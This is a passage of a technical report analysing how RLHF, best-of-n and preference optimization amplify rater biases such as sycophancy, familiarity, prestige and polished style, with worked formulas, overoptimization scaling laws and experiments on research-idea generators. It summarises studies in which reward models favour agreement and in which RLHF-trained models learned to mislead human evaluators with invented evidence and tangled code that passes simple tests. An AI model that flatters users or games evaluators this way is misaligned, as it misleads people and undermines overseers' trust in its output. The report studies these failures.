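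### Which features become more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how the exponential formula affects a model's behavior. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Their optimization results apply to any feature $g(y)$ whose values stay within fixed limits, such as one that equals 1 for familiar ideas and 0 for others.

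Under the formula, the optimized generator's average for the feature is the base generator's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the base generator's average of $g$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

A feature becomes more common exactly when its covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ is positive among the base generator's ideas, meaning that the two tend to be high together.

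For a feature that an idea either has or lacks, the result is simpler. Let $q$ be the share of base ideas that have it, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among ideas with and without it. The share changes by

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

If familiar ideas all score 0.5 and the others score 0, then at β = 4 the share of familiar ideas rises by 0.24 × (7.39 − 1) ÷ 3.56, or 0.43, from 40% to 83% as before.

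When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is roughly $\beta q(1-q)$ times the mean reward gap, the difference in mean reward between ideas with and without the feature. The direction of the change then depends only on the sign of that gap. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 12 percentage points per unit of β, very close to the exact change at β = 1.

This mathematics doesn't depend on sycophancy, but using it to predict that familiar framing will spread in research ideas is still an inference. Shapira and colleagues didn't study research proposals, and we can't tell from the formulas whether a reward model for proposals scores familiar ones higher.

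Best-of-*n* follows a similar rule. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes a feature's frequency by *n* times the covariance between the feature and $U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of base ideas that score no higher than the idea in question. Because $U$ depends only on rank, the size of a bonus matters only if it changes the ranking. If ideas differed only in familiarity, the best of eight would be familiar unless all eight were unfamiliar, so 98% of winners would be familiar whether the bonus was 0.5 or 0.005. Differences in merit weaken the effect. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a half-point bonus raises the share of familiar ideas from 40% to 57% with eight drafts and to 68% with 64.

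How closely best-of-*n* resembles KL-penalized training depends on *n*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods become close when *n* grows exponentially with output length. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds that this is not guaranteed in general for a fixed *n*. In experiments, however, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the benefit of collecting more comparisons for the reward model followed the same curve under both methods.

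### When amplification does not occur

If familiar and unfamiliar ideas have the same distribution of rewards, training leaves their shares unchanged at any β. If unfamiliar ideas tend to get higher rewards, training makes familiar ideas rarer. This could happen with a reward model trained on the judgments of reviewers like those in Si and colleagues' study, who preferred the AI's ideas and rated them as more novel.

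Optimization can't make a feature much more common if the base generator already shows it almost always, as may be the case with promotional wording. It also can't introduce a feature that the base generator never shows, because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. It can, however, make a rare feature common. If 1% of base ideas are familiar, a half-point gap raises the share to only 7% at β = 4, but to 60% at β = 10.

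The third possibility is that a few unfamiliar ideas have exceptionally high rewards. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. To illustrate it, suppose every familiar idea scores 0.5, while 99% of unfamiliar ideas score 0 and the outstanding 1% score 3. Familiar ideas have the higher average, and at β = 1 their share rises from 40% to 48%. But $e^{\beta r}$ grows much faster with β for the outstanding ideas. Above a β of about 1.6 the familiar share falls below 40%, and at β = 4 it is only 0.3%.

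This kind of rescue requires a reward model that scores outstanding unfamiliar ideas far above the rest. There is little reason to expect that from models trained on ratings of proposals, since experts have shown little ability to rank strong proposals and may mark down the most novel ones. The highest scores can also be fitting errors, in which case optimization would replace familiar ideas with ones the reward model overrates.

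### How raters' bias becomes a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between a familiar idea and an unfamiliar one. Only these mixed pairs can show which kind a rater prefers, because in every other pair both ideas are familiar or both are unfamiliar.

The bias statistic is the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the familiar idea. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the familiar idea wins divided by the probability that it loses. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the mean reward gap equals this statistic. If raters prefer the familiar idea 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the statistic is 0.49, or about the half point in the example.

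Because the statistic averages log-odds, familiar ideas can win most comparisons without having a positive gap. Suppose they win 62% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other tenth, where the unfamiliar idea is clearly better. They win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is −0.02, so weak optimization would make them very slightly rarer.

Raters don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model, particularly when training pools people with different tastes. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still at least

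$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $B$ is the bias statistic, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting the probabilities for mixed pairs, and every such probability, actual or predicted, lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With a statistic of 0.49 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average error of 3 percentage points still guarantees a gap of at least 0.16. An error of 5 points guarantees nothing, although the gap may well be positive anyway.

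*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same reasoning to raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If the shift raises the chance of preferring one kind of answer from 50% to 53%, it adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. At β = 10, that multiplies the odds of such an answer by 3.3, enough to raise its share of the output from 40% to 69%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they say that nobody has measured the size of the effect in real systems.

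The comparison with sycophancy is weakest on what counts as bias. Shapira and colleagues study false beliefs, so a rater who prefers agreement rewards a mistake. Research ideas have no known correct answer to check against, so a positive statistic could reflect expertise instead of bias. The example avoids this problem only by assuming that the two ideas are equally valuable.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters reward agreement because a person who writes a question and then judges the answers may prefer the answer that matches her own misconception. If so, having someone else judge the answers should reduce the bias. This would probably reduce consensus bias in research less, since a second rater from the same field is likely to accept the same consensus.

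### Experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took questions from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's position in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

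The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. On most prompts, the correcting responses scored higher, as the models' developers would want.

The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behavior. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*n* to a different model's natural responses. As *n* grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the others. Part of this result follows mathematically, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that other models had been instructed to write, so it might not have predicted what happened with natural ones.

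The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one pair of models and one strength of training.

The reward gaps may partly reflect style. A response written under instructions to support the user probably sounds warmer and more confident than one written to correct the user, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. This is a flaw in testing a prediction about agreement, and a reward gap between familiar and unfamiliar research proposals could also come from their wording. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would stop a known feature from spreading, but they didn't test it.

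### Reproducing a bias, amplifying it and losing value

If raters prefer the more familiar of two equally valuable ideas 62% of the time, a reward model that matches their preferences reproduces their bias. A generator could also reproduce it by writing familiar ideas 62% of the time, but *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that standard training does not generally preserve the raters' proportions. Without a KL penalty, a generator trained on a 51-to-49 preference between two answers would always give the majority's answer. With the penalty, the optimal generator matches the raters only if the base generator assigns all answers equal probability and the penalty's weight, β, is 1.

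Amplification can begin before the generator's output is as lopsided as the raters' choices, because it is measured from the base generator. The share of familiar ideas starts at 40% and rises to 52% at β = 1. It reaches the raters' 62% at a β of about 1.8, and beyond that the generator's output overstates their preference.

Amplifying a bias does not necessarily reduce the value of the research. Suppose that half of all ideas are strong and worth 1, the other half are weak and worth 0, and familiarity is unrelated to strength. The reward model adds half a point for strength and half a point for familiarity. At β = 10, 99% of the ideas are familiar and 99% are strong. The average value rises from 0.50 to 0.99, and the amplified bias toward familiar ideas does not lower it.

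It does have a downside if unfamiliar ideas have extra value that raters overlook, such as a chance of opening a new line of work. The last two columns of the table add 0.3 or 0.9 to the value of every unfamiliar idea without changing the rewards.

| β | Familiar ideas | Strong ideas | Average value, extra of 0.3 | Average value, extra of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 40% | 50% | 0.68 | 1.04 |
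| 1 | 52% | 62% | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 83% | 88% | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an extra of 0.9, the average value rises slightly and then falls below where it started, because the loss of unfamiliar ideas outweighs the gain in strong ones. With an extra of 0.3, it rises steadily from 0.68 to 1.00, even as unfamiliar ideas almost disappear. A developer who compared the optimized generator only with the base generator would see this improvement, but not that the same training without the half point for familiarity would have reached 1.17.

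## Overoptimization and the exploitation of writing style

The examples so far have mostly assumed a reward model that copies its raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models also have fitting error, which a generator can learn to exploit. Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while what it was meant to measure falls. Researchers have studied overoptimization far more than the amplification of raters' own biases, and the two are easy to confuse.

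### The gold-standard experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because they have to rate new output at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

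The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base generator, the gain in gold score fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors reverse the rise. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

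For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on the number of drafts:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.2 for 8 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, choosing the best of 8 drafts raises the gold score by 0.86 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 drafts and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 drafts was a prediction.

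Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size mattered less. With the same proxy, the gold scores for generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain. For example, if the noise had half the variance of the gold score, a proxy gain of 1.5 would correspond to a gold gain of 1.0. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy saw in training, and the proxy scores such responses less reliably.

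### Why a shared bias doesn't appear as a decline

In this experiment, the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the set-up doesn't capture a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The curves therefore measure fitting error but not expert bias.

Suppose the gold model gives proposals on fashionable topics an extra half point. The proxy learns this bonus from its labels, and the optimized generator writes about fashionable topics more often. The gold model adds the same half point when it scores the new proposals, so the bias appears on the graph as an improvement.

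Under the exponential formula from the last section, if the proxy and the gold model give identical scores, the average gold score changes with β at a rate equal to the variance of the scores among the generator's proposals. A variance can't be negative, so the average gold score can't fall as β increases, however biased the gold model is. In the earlier example, where raters overlooked an extra value of 0.9 in unfamiliar ideas, the average value of the ideas fell from 1.04 in the base generator to 1.00 at β = 10, while the raters' average score for the same ideas would have risen from 0.45 to 0.99.

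A real proxy has fitting errors as well as inherited bias, so its gold score may still peak and then fall as optimization continues. But stopping optimization at the peak doesn't prevent the bias from spreading. Going from 40% familiar ideas to 100% requires a KL divergence of only 0.92, which is less than choosing the best of eight drafts produces, although best-of-*n* also selects for other things.

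A more accurate reward model can make the inherited bias worse. In the invented example, halving $b$ would move the peak from a KL divergence of 6.25 to 25. A developer who always stops at the peak would then optimize much harder against a reward model that still has the same inherited bias.

### More comparisons, or no reward model

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the experiment with newer models and varies the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores. The highest gold score reached through optimization grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a formula using $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

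The theory behind this result puts an upper limit on the gain in gold score:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given request. The limit depends on $M$ because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. We have no reason from the comparisons to rate any other response above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of $2pM$ responses is only about $\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean.

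Suppose researchers have made 2,000 comparisons of proposals, and 1% of the proposals are relevant to a given request. The logarithm is then 3.7, so in this theory a KL divergence much above that adds little. But 3.7 is still four times the divergence that eliminates unfamiliar ideas in the earlier example. The study also used a model as its gold standard and left tests with human preferences to future work, so its results can't reveal a shared bias either.

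Some developers do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exponential formula gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_\beta(y)}{p_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

so the change in an idea's probability can serve as its score. Direct preference optimization uses this to train the generator on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this method and two similar ones on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

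Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Weakly constrained models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, and the smallest model deteriorated soonest. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, and the comparisons contain the raters' preferences either way.

### Why style is easy to exploit

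Length shows how rewarding a stylistic feature can go wrong. Longer answers in the training data may be better because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model can then learn to reward length itself, and the generator adds words without adding information. Alternatively, extra length may improve answers up to a point, but the reward model keeps rewarding it beyond that point. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

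Style also varies a lot among a generator's drafts. Eight drafts of a proposal might contain the same idea and differ only in length and confidence. Because GRPO rescales rewards, even a slight preference for confident wording could then provide the entire training signal.

A generator can also change its style without sacrificing other qualities of a proposal. It can add a sentence about broad significance to any proposal, good or bad, but a better experimental design has to suit the particular question. The reward model probably also learns style more easily, because the same stylistic features appear in proposals on every topic. Almost every pair of proposals differs in length and so provides evidence about whether raters like long proposals, but very few pairs provide evidence about whether a particular control group is worth its cost.

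Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted their models' learned preferences better when the models were smaller or were held closer to the base generator. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies more on simple features. If that is also true of research proposals, a strict KL penalty might prevent the generator from learning better research design while still letting it learn a more impressive style.

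### Length, formatting and confidence in current reward models

Early reward models were often very poor at separating style from substance. RM-Bench is a test that pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies their style. In its easy setting the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard setting the incorrect one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these scores, where guessing would give 50%:

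| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million comparisons | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The first model did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The best recent model does much better, and is nearly as accurate in that case as in the easy setting. But small recent models still do poorly, and developers may prefer them because training requires so many scores.

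Other tests show that the problem remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, including the one then leading the general benchmark RewardBench 2, and found persistent biases as well as signs that some models had overcorrected for length. In a small demonstration in *reward-lens* (2026), one reward model penalized confident wording and elaborate formatting while another rewarded both. The demonstration used only two pairs of responses for each feature, so it shows at most that the direction of a bias can differ between models.

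*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for unwanted preferences without specifying them in advance. From 50 pairs of responses scored by an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six likely preferences, including redundant elaboration and "polished or prestigious language". RM-Mistral-7B learned from general preference data rather than researchers' judgments, so a reward model for research could prefer prestigious-sounding language before any expert has rated a proposal.

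Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared how strongly such judges and human raters favored longer responses. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 points stronger than the humans' and Llama 3.3 70B's was 9.9 points stronger, while two smaller models favored length slightly less than humans did. The average difference across judges was 4.7 points, or 6.5 excluding three judges of low validity. These figures measure only how far judges depart from human preference, so a judge that favored long answers as much as people do would score zero, even if people favor them too much.

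### Persuading human evaluators

If persuasive writing misleads people in the same way it misleads a reward model, they may approve of the reward model's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems, both of which have known answers. On the story questions, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against either a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbots, or one based on people's judgments of such arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs also relied on simple tests.

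Human evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it. They had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
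| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and made more consistent arguments for them, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators didn't seem to put in less effort. They spent slightly more time on the trained models' programs than on those written before training, and wrote slightly more tests for them. A developer who used human approval as the gold standard would have recorded an improvement in all three cases.

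But the training set-up had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the text the model was given. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

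Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the model had learned to answer correctly, not just to argue well. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

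The original researchers told them that the information was limited on purpose, since people often can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper presents the set-up as standard training and doesn't mention these limits. Its numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

These results may be more relevant to research proposals than to ordinary question answering. When full stories were available, being right was an effective way to earn rewards. A reward model for research proposals has no equivalent of the full story, so it has to score a plan on whether it sounds likely to work, much as the flawed reward models did. It can still check some content, such as whether the method fits the question, so the comparison probably overstates the danger.

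### Language-model reviewers and unsound papers

Studies cited in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges favor an authoritative tone and fluent style, which are unrelated to correctness. The paper's own benchmark covers 12 kinds of bias and counts only cases that the judge originally got right, which helps separate bias from an inability to identify the correct answer.

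*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes tests in which the wrong answer has the more impressive style. In one, the wrong answer claims to be "definitively established" while the correct one is tentative. In another, the wrong answer cites an invented authority, such as a researcher at MIT, and in a third it has equations and headings while the correct one is plain text. The first test varies the confidence of both answers, so a judge that fails it could be either rewarding confidence or penalizing doubt. The difference matters for research proposals because a generator that learned to avoid expressing doubt would stop mentioning how a project might fail.

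A research paper can combine all of these features. In tests in 2025 and 2026, language-model reviewers accepted some complete papers that were well presented but unsound. How worrying this is depends on the flaw. No reviewer can detect invented data from the text alone if the numbers are consistent, so accepting such a paper isn't necessarily a sign of presentation bias. A paper whose conclusion contradicts its own results is a better test, because the reviewer can see the contradiction in the text.

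The earlier test for promotional wording, which compares original and plain versions of a text, would also work on a pair of papers, one sound and one unsound. If polish raised both papers' acceptance rates by the same amount, the reviewers would be biased by presentation but could still recognize unsound work. If polish helped the unsound paper more, it would be hiding the flaws. Human reviewers should get the same papers, since they may make the same mistakes. Kusumegi and colleagues' data suggest that complex machine-written prose didn't impress reviewers at ICLR 2024, but those papers hadn't been optimized to please them.

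### Whether better reward models have solved the problem

A developer could reasonably reply that much of this is out of date. The best reward model in the RM-Bench comparison rarely chooses an elaborate wrong answer over a plain correct one, and there are now several ways to correct models that do. *RewardExplainer* used the preferences it found to create new training data, which improved three reward models on two tests of bias while largely preserving their general accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five stylistic biases, including those toward length and bold text, by intervening when the model scores a response, without retraining the model.

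For length and formatting, the reply is largely right about the best models when a correct answer is available. But a high score on RM-Bench doesn't prove that a model has no preference for style. Suppose a reward model gives three points for a correct answer and half a point for elaborate formatting. It will choose the correct answer in every hard pair. If it compares two equally good proposals, the half point determines its choice, and at β = 4 optimization multiplies the odds of elaborate formatting by 7.4. To find such a bias, a test has to measure the difference in score between two versions of the same proposal, not just count correct choices.

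*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias, such as length, redirects optimization toward related cues, including agreement with the user and expressed confidence. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found in experiments with direct methods that penalizing length changed the relation between quality and KL divergence, but quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. A length penalty can also overcorrect, since a proposal may be longer because it explains how the experiment would work.

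Whether a correction succeeds also depends on the standard used to judge it. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests its corrections partly on cases where people preferred a response other than the longer, more formatted one. These cases show whether a model has learned that people don't always prefer the more elaborate response. But the test treats people's choices as correct, so it can't identify cases where polish misled them.

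The methods also work best on features that someone can vary without changing the content. An editor can remove bold text or promotional words from a proposal and leave the idea intact. Replacing a fashionable topic with an unfashionable one produces a different proposal, possibly with a different research value, so the original has no neutral version for comparison. A reward model could therefore pass every test for style bias and still favor conventional ideas.

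## Experiments with idea generators trained against learned judges

Most experiments on overoptimization use chatbots, summaries or questions with known answers, but a few teams have trained generators of research ideas against a model that judges ideas. This report has already discussed three of these experiments, by Gu and colleagues, by Tong and colleagues, and in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. A fourth, *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), rewards a generator for producing the same idea as a paper accepted at a conference.

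| Experiment | What earns a reward | Generator | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A high score from a model of one rater's taste, minus penalties | Qwen3-8B | The same rater (two researchers, three language models) |
| Tong and colleagues | Looking more citable than other drafts | Qwen3, 4 and 30 billion parameters | Three language models |
| *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* | A high predicted number of citations per year | Qwen3-8B | Three language models |
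| Salimi and colleagues | Matching an accepted paper's method | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Language models and human experts |

In all four, evaluators mostly preferred the trained generator's ideas to the base generator's. But none of the teams set out to measure prestige or consensus bias, so the evidence on bias is indirect.

### Learning one rater's taste

Gu and colleagues took 400 requests submitted to an online ideation service and had five language models write 400 ideas each, giving five ideas per request. The raters were the two PhD researchers and three other language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The team tested each rater's reward model on the judgments of all five raters. The table shows how often each reward model ordered a pair of ideas the same way as each rater. Guessing would give 50%.

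| Rater | Terra's model | Gemini's model | Haiku's model | PhD 1's model | PhD 2's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Each rater's own reward model was the most accurate for that rater, but for PhD 1 it beat PhD 2's model by only two points. Even that margin may be inflated, because the team kept the version of each reward model that did best for its own rater on these same test requests. So most of what a reward model learned about one researcher also applied to the other.

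The two researchers may share a sense of quality, a bias, or a preference for the output of particular language models. The five models that wrote the ideas range from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reward model could do well just by recognizing the stronger models' prose. That would resemble prestige bias, since an idea's score would depend on which model wrote it. Comparing the researchers' scores with a ranking based only on which model wrote each idea would show how much of the reward model's accuracy comes from this.

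The language models were poor stand-ins for the researchers. Haiku's reward model agreed with PhD 2 on fewer than half of the pairs, and the best of the three reached only 62%. Some of the disagreement may be because the reward models for the language-model raters were also given a literature review, which the researchers' reward models weren't. Even so, a language model's approval seems to be weak evidence that a researcher would approve. This matters for the citation experiments, where language models did all the judging.

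To train the generators, Gu and colleagues subtracted several penalties from the reward model's score for taste:

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

Each $s_d$ is a score from 0 to 4 from a separate language model, the quality judge, for one of five qualities: faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The last two terms penalize a wrong format and ideas longer than 2,000 characters. The team used no KL penalty. The researchers' ratings span four points, from −2 to 2, while the five quality penalties can add up to five points. The quality judge may therefore have influenced the generators trained for the two researchers as much as the researchers themselves did.

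Each researcher then compared 30 ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. PhD 1 preferred the trained generator's idea 19 times and PhD 2 preferred it 17 times. If both had chosen at random, the combined result would be at least this lopsided about 15% of the time. GPT-4.1 also isn't the base generator, so even a clear preference for the trained generators wouldn't show what training had changed.

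Only Terra compared a trained generator with its base, and it chose the trained generator's idea in 60 of 76 cases. The result was the same when the reward model first picked the best of eight drafts from the base generator, so by Terra's judgments, reinforcement learning improved the ideas more than this selection did.

One comparison offers weak evidence of amplification. The reward models for Gemini and Haiku were almost interchangeable, each predicting the other rater's choices about as well as that rater's own model did. Yet when Gemini and Haiku compared ideas from the two generators trained on those reward models, each preferred its own generator's idea in 19 of 30 cases. Small differences between the reward models may have become larger differences between the generators, as the exponential formula predicts. Chance would produce a combined result this uneven about one time in 20.

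### What the quality judge and neutral rewriting did

The team also trained three reduced versions of Terra's generator, and Terra compared each with the full version.

| Part removed | Full version preferred |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Reward model for taste | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

Without the quality judge, the generator optimized a model of Terra's preferences with little restraint, and Terra overwhelmingly preferred the full version. This points to fitting error in the reward model. If it had copied Terra's preferences exactly, Terra should have preferred the generator that concentrated on its score. The quality judge seems to have corrected much of the error. But the experiment couldn't reveal a bias in Terra's own preferences, because Terra both supplied the training scores and judged the results.

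Neutral rewriting is the part aimed most directly at presentation bias. Before the reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain language, removing promotional words and unsupported certainty but keeping the scientific content. The generator still learns from its original text, but hype no longer raises its taste score. Terra slightly favored the version with rewriting, by 45 to 31, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

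The experiment was a poor test of rewriting, so that result doesn't show that rewriting is useless. Every generator's instructions already forbade promotional language, which left less for the rewriter to remove. The quality judge read the original wording, so hype could still have swayed it. Terra may also have favored the more promotional ideas, in which case successful rewriting would have reduced the full version's wins. Counting promotional words in the two generators' ideas would be a better test. Even if rewriting worked perfectly, it would not affect consensus bias, and the same is true of other corrections for style.

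Gu and colleagues print one pair of ideas from before and after training on Haiku's scores. The generator was asked for ideas on building practice environments for language models that use tools. Before training, it proposed a new framework in which several agents interact and the environment changes over time. After training, it proposed comparing two existing ways of keeping track of the environment's state. The reward model scored the first idea 3.27 and the second 4.64. The second proposal names ten earlier systems, while the first names none.

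A skeptic could see both biases here, because the project became a comparison of established approaches and the text gained many recognizable names. But the second proposal is more specific and much easier to test, and the instructions called for a contribution grounded in the literature. One example can't settle which description is better, but it suggests what to count in a larger sample.

### Judges that learned from citations

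The judge that Tong and colleagues trained reads two papers' titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations. The team counts an answer as correct only if the judge picks the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3%. A 30-billion-parameter version reached 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. About 83% of the training pairs come from physics, but the three generated ideas the team prints in full all concern language models.

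The trained judges also got better at predicting things other than citations. On pairs of papers that differed in Altmetric score, a measure of online attention, the smaller judge's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 82.6%. The team takes this as evidence that scientific judgment carries over from one measure to another. It could equally mean that the judge learned what attracts attention. The team acknowledges that Altmetric scores don't measure scientific quality.

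Tong and colleagues checked whether the judges were just picking famous authors or popular topics. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, came from the same three months and belonged to the same subfield. Another 245 pairs had very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so the judges must have learned something beyond a professor's reputation or a broad topic.

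But a judge that does well when reputations are equal can still favor the more prestigious paper when they aren't. If a judge adds half a point for a famous laboratory, the bonus cancels out in every pair where both papers have it. The test shows that the judges use information other than prestige, but it doesn't rule out a prestige bonus. As with style, measuring that bonus would require comparing scores for two versions of the same abstract that differ only in signs of prestige.

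A sample of the larger judge's reasoning suggests that it can use such clues. It correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would receive more citations than a paper on extracting information from text, and it listed "Institutional and Brand Influence" as one of its reasons. The judge had no author list, but it could identify the institution from the name Gemini. The team chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the judge reasons this way, and a model's written reasons don't always match what determines its answer. Institutional influence is a good reason to predict more citations, but it becomes a bias when a generator's reward depends on it.

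### How much of the gain came from citations

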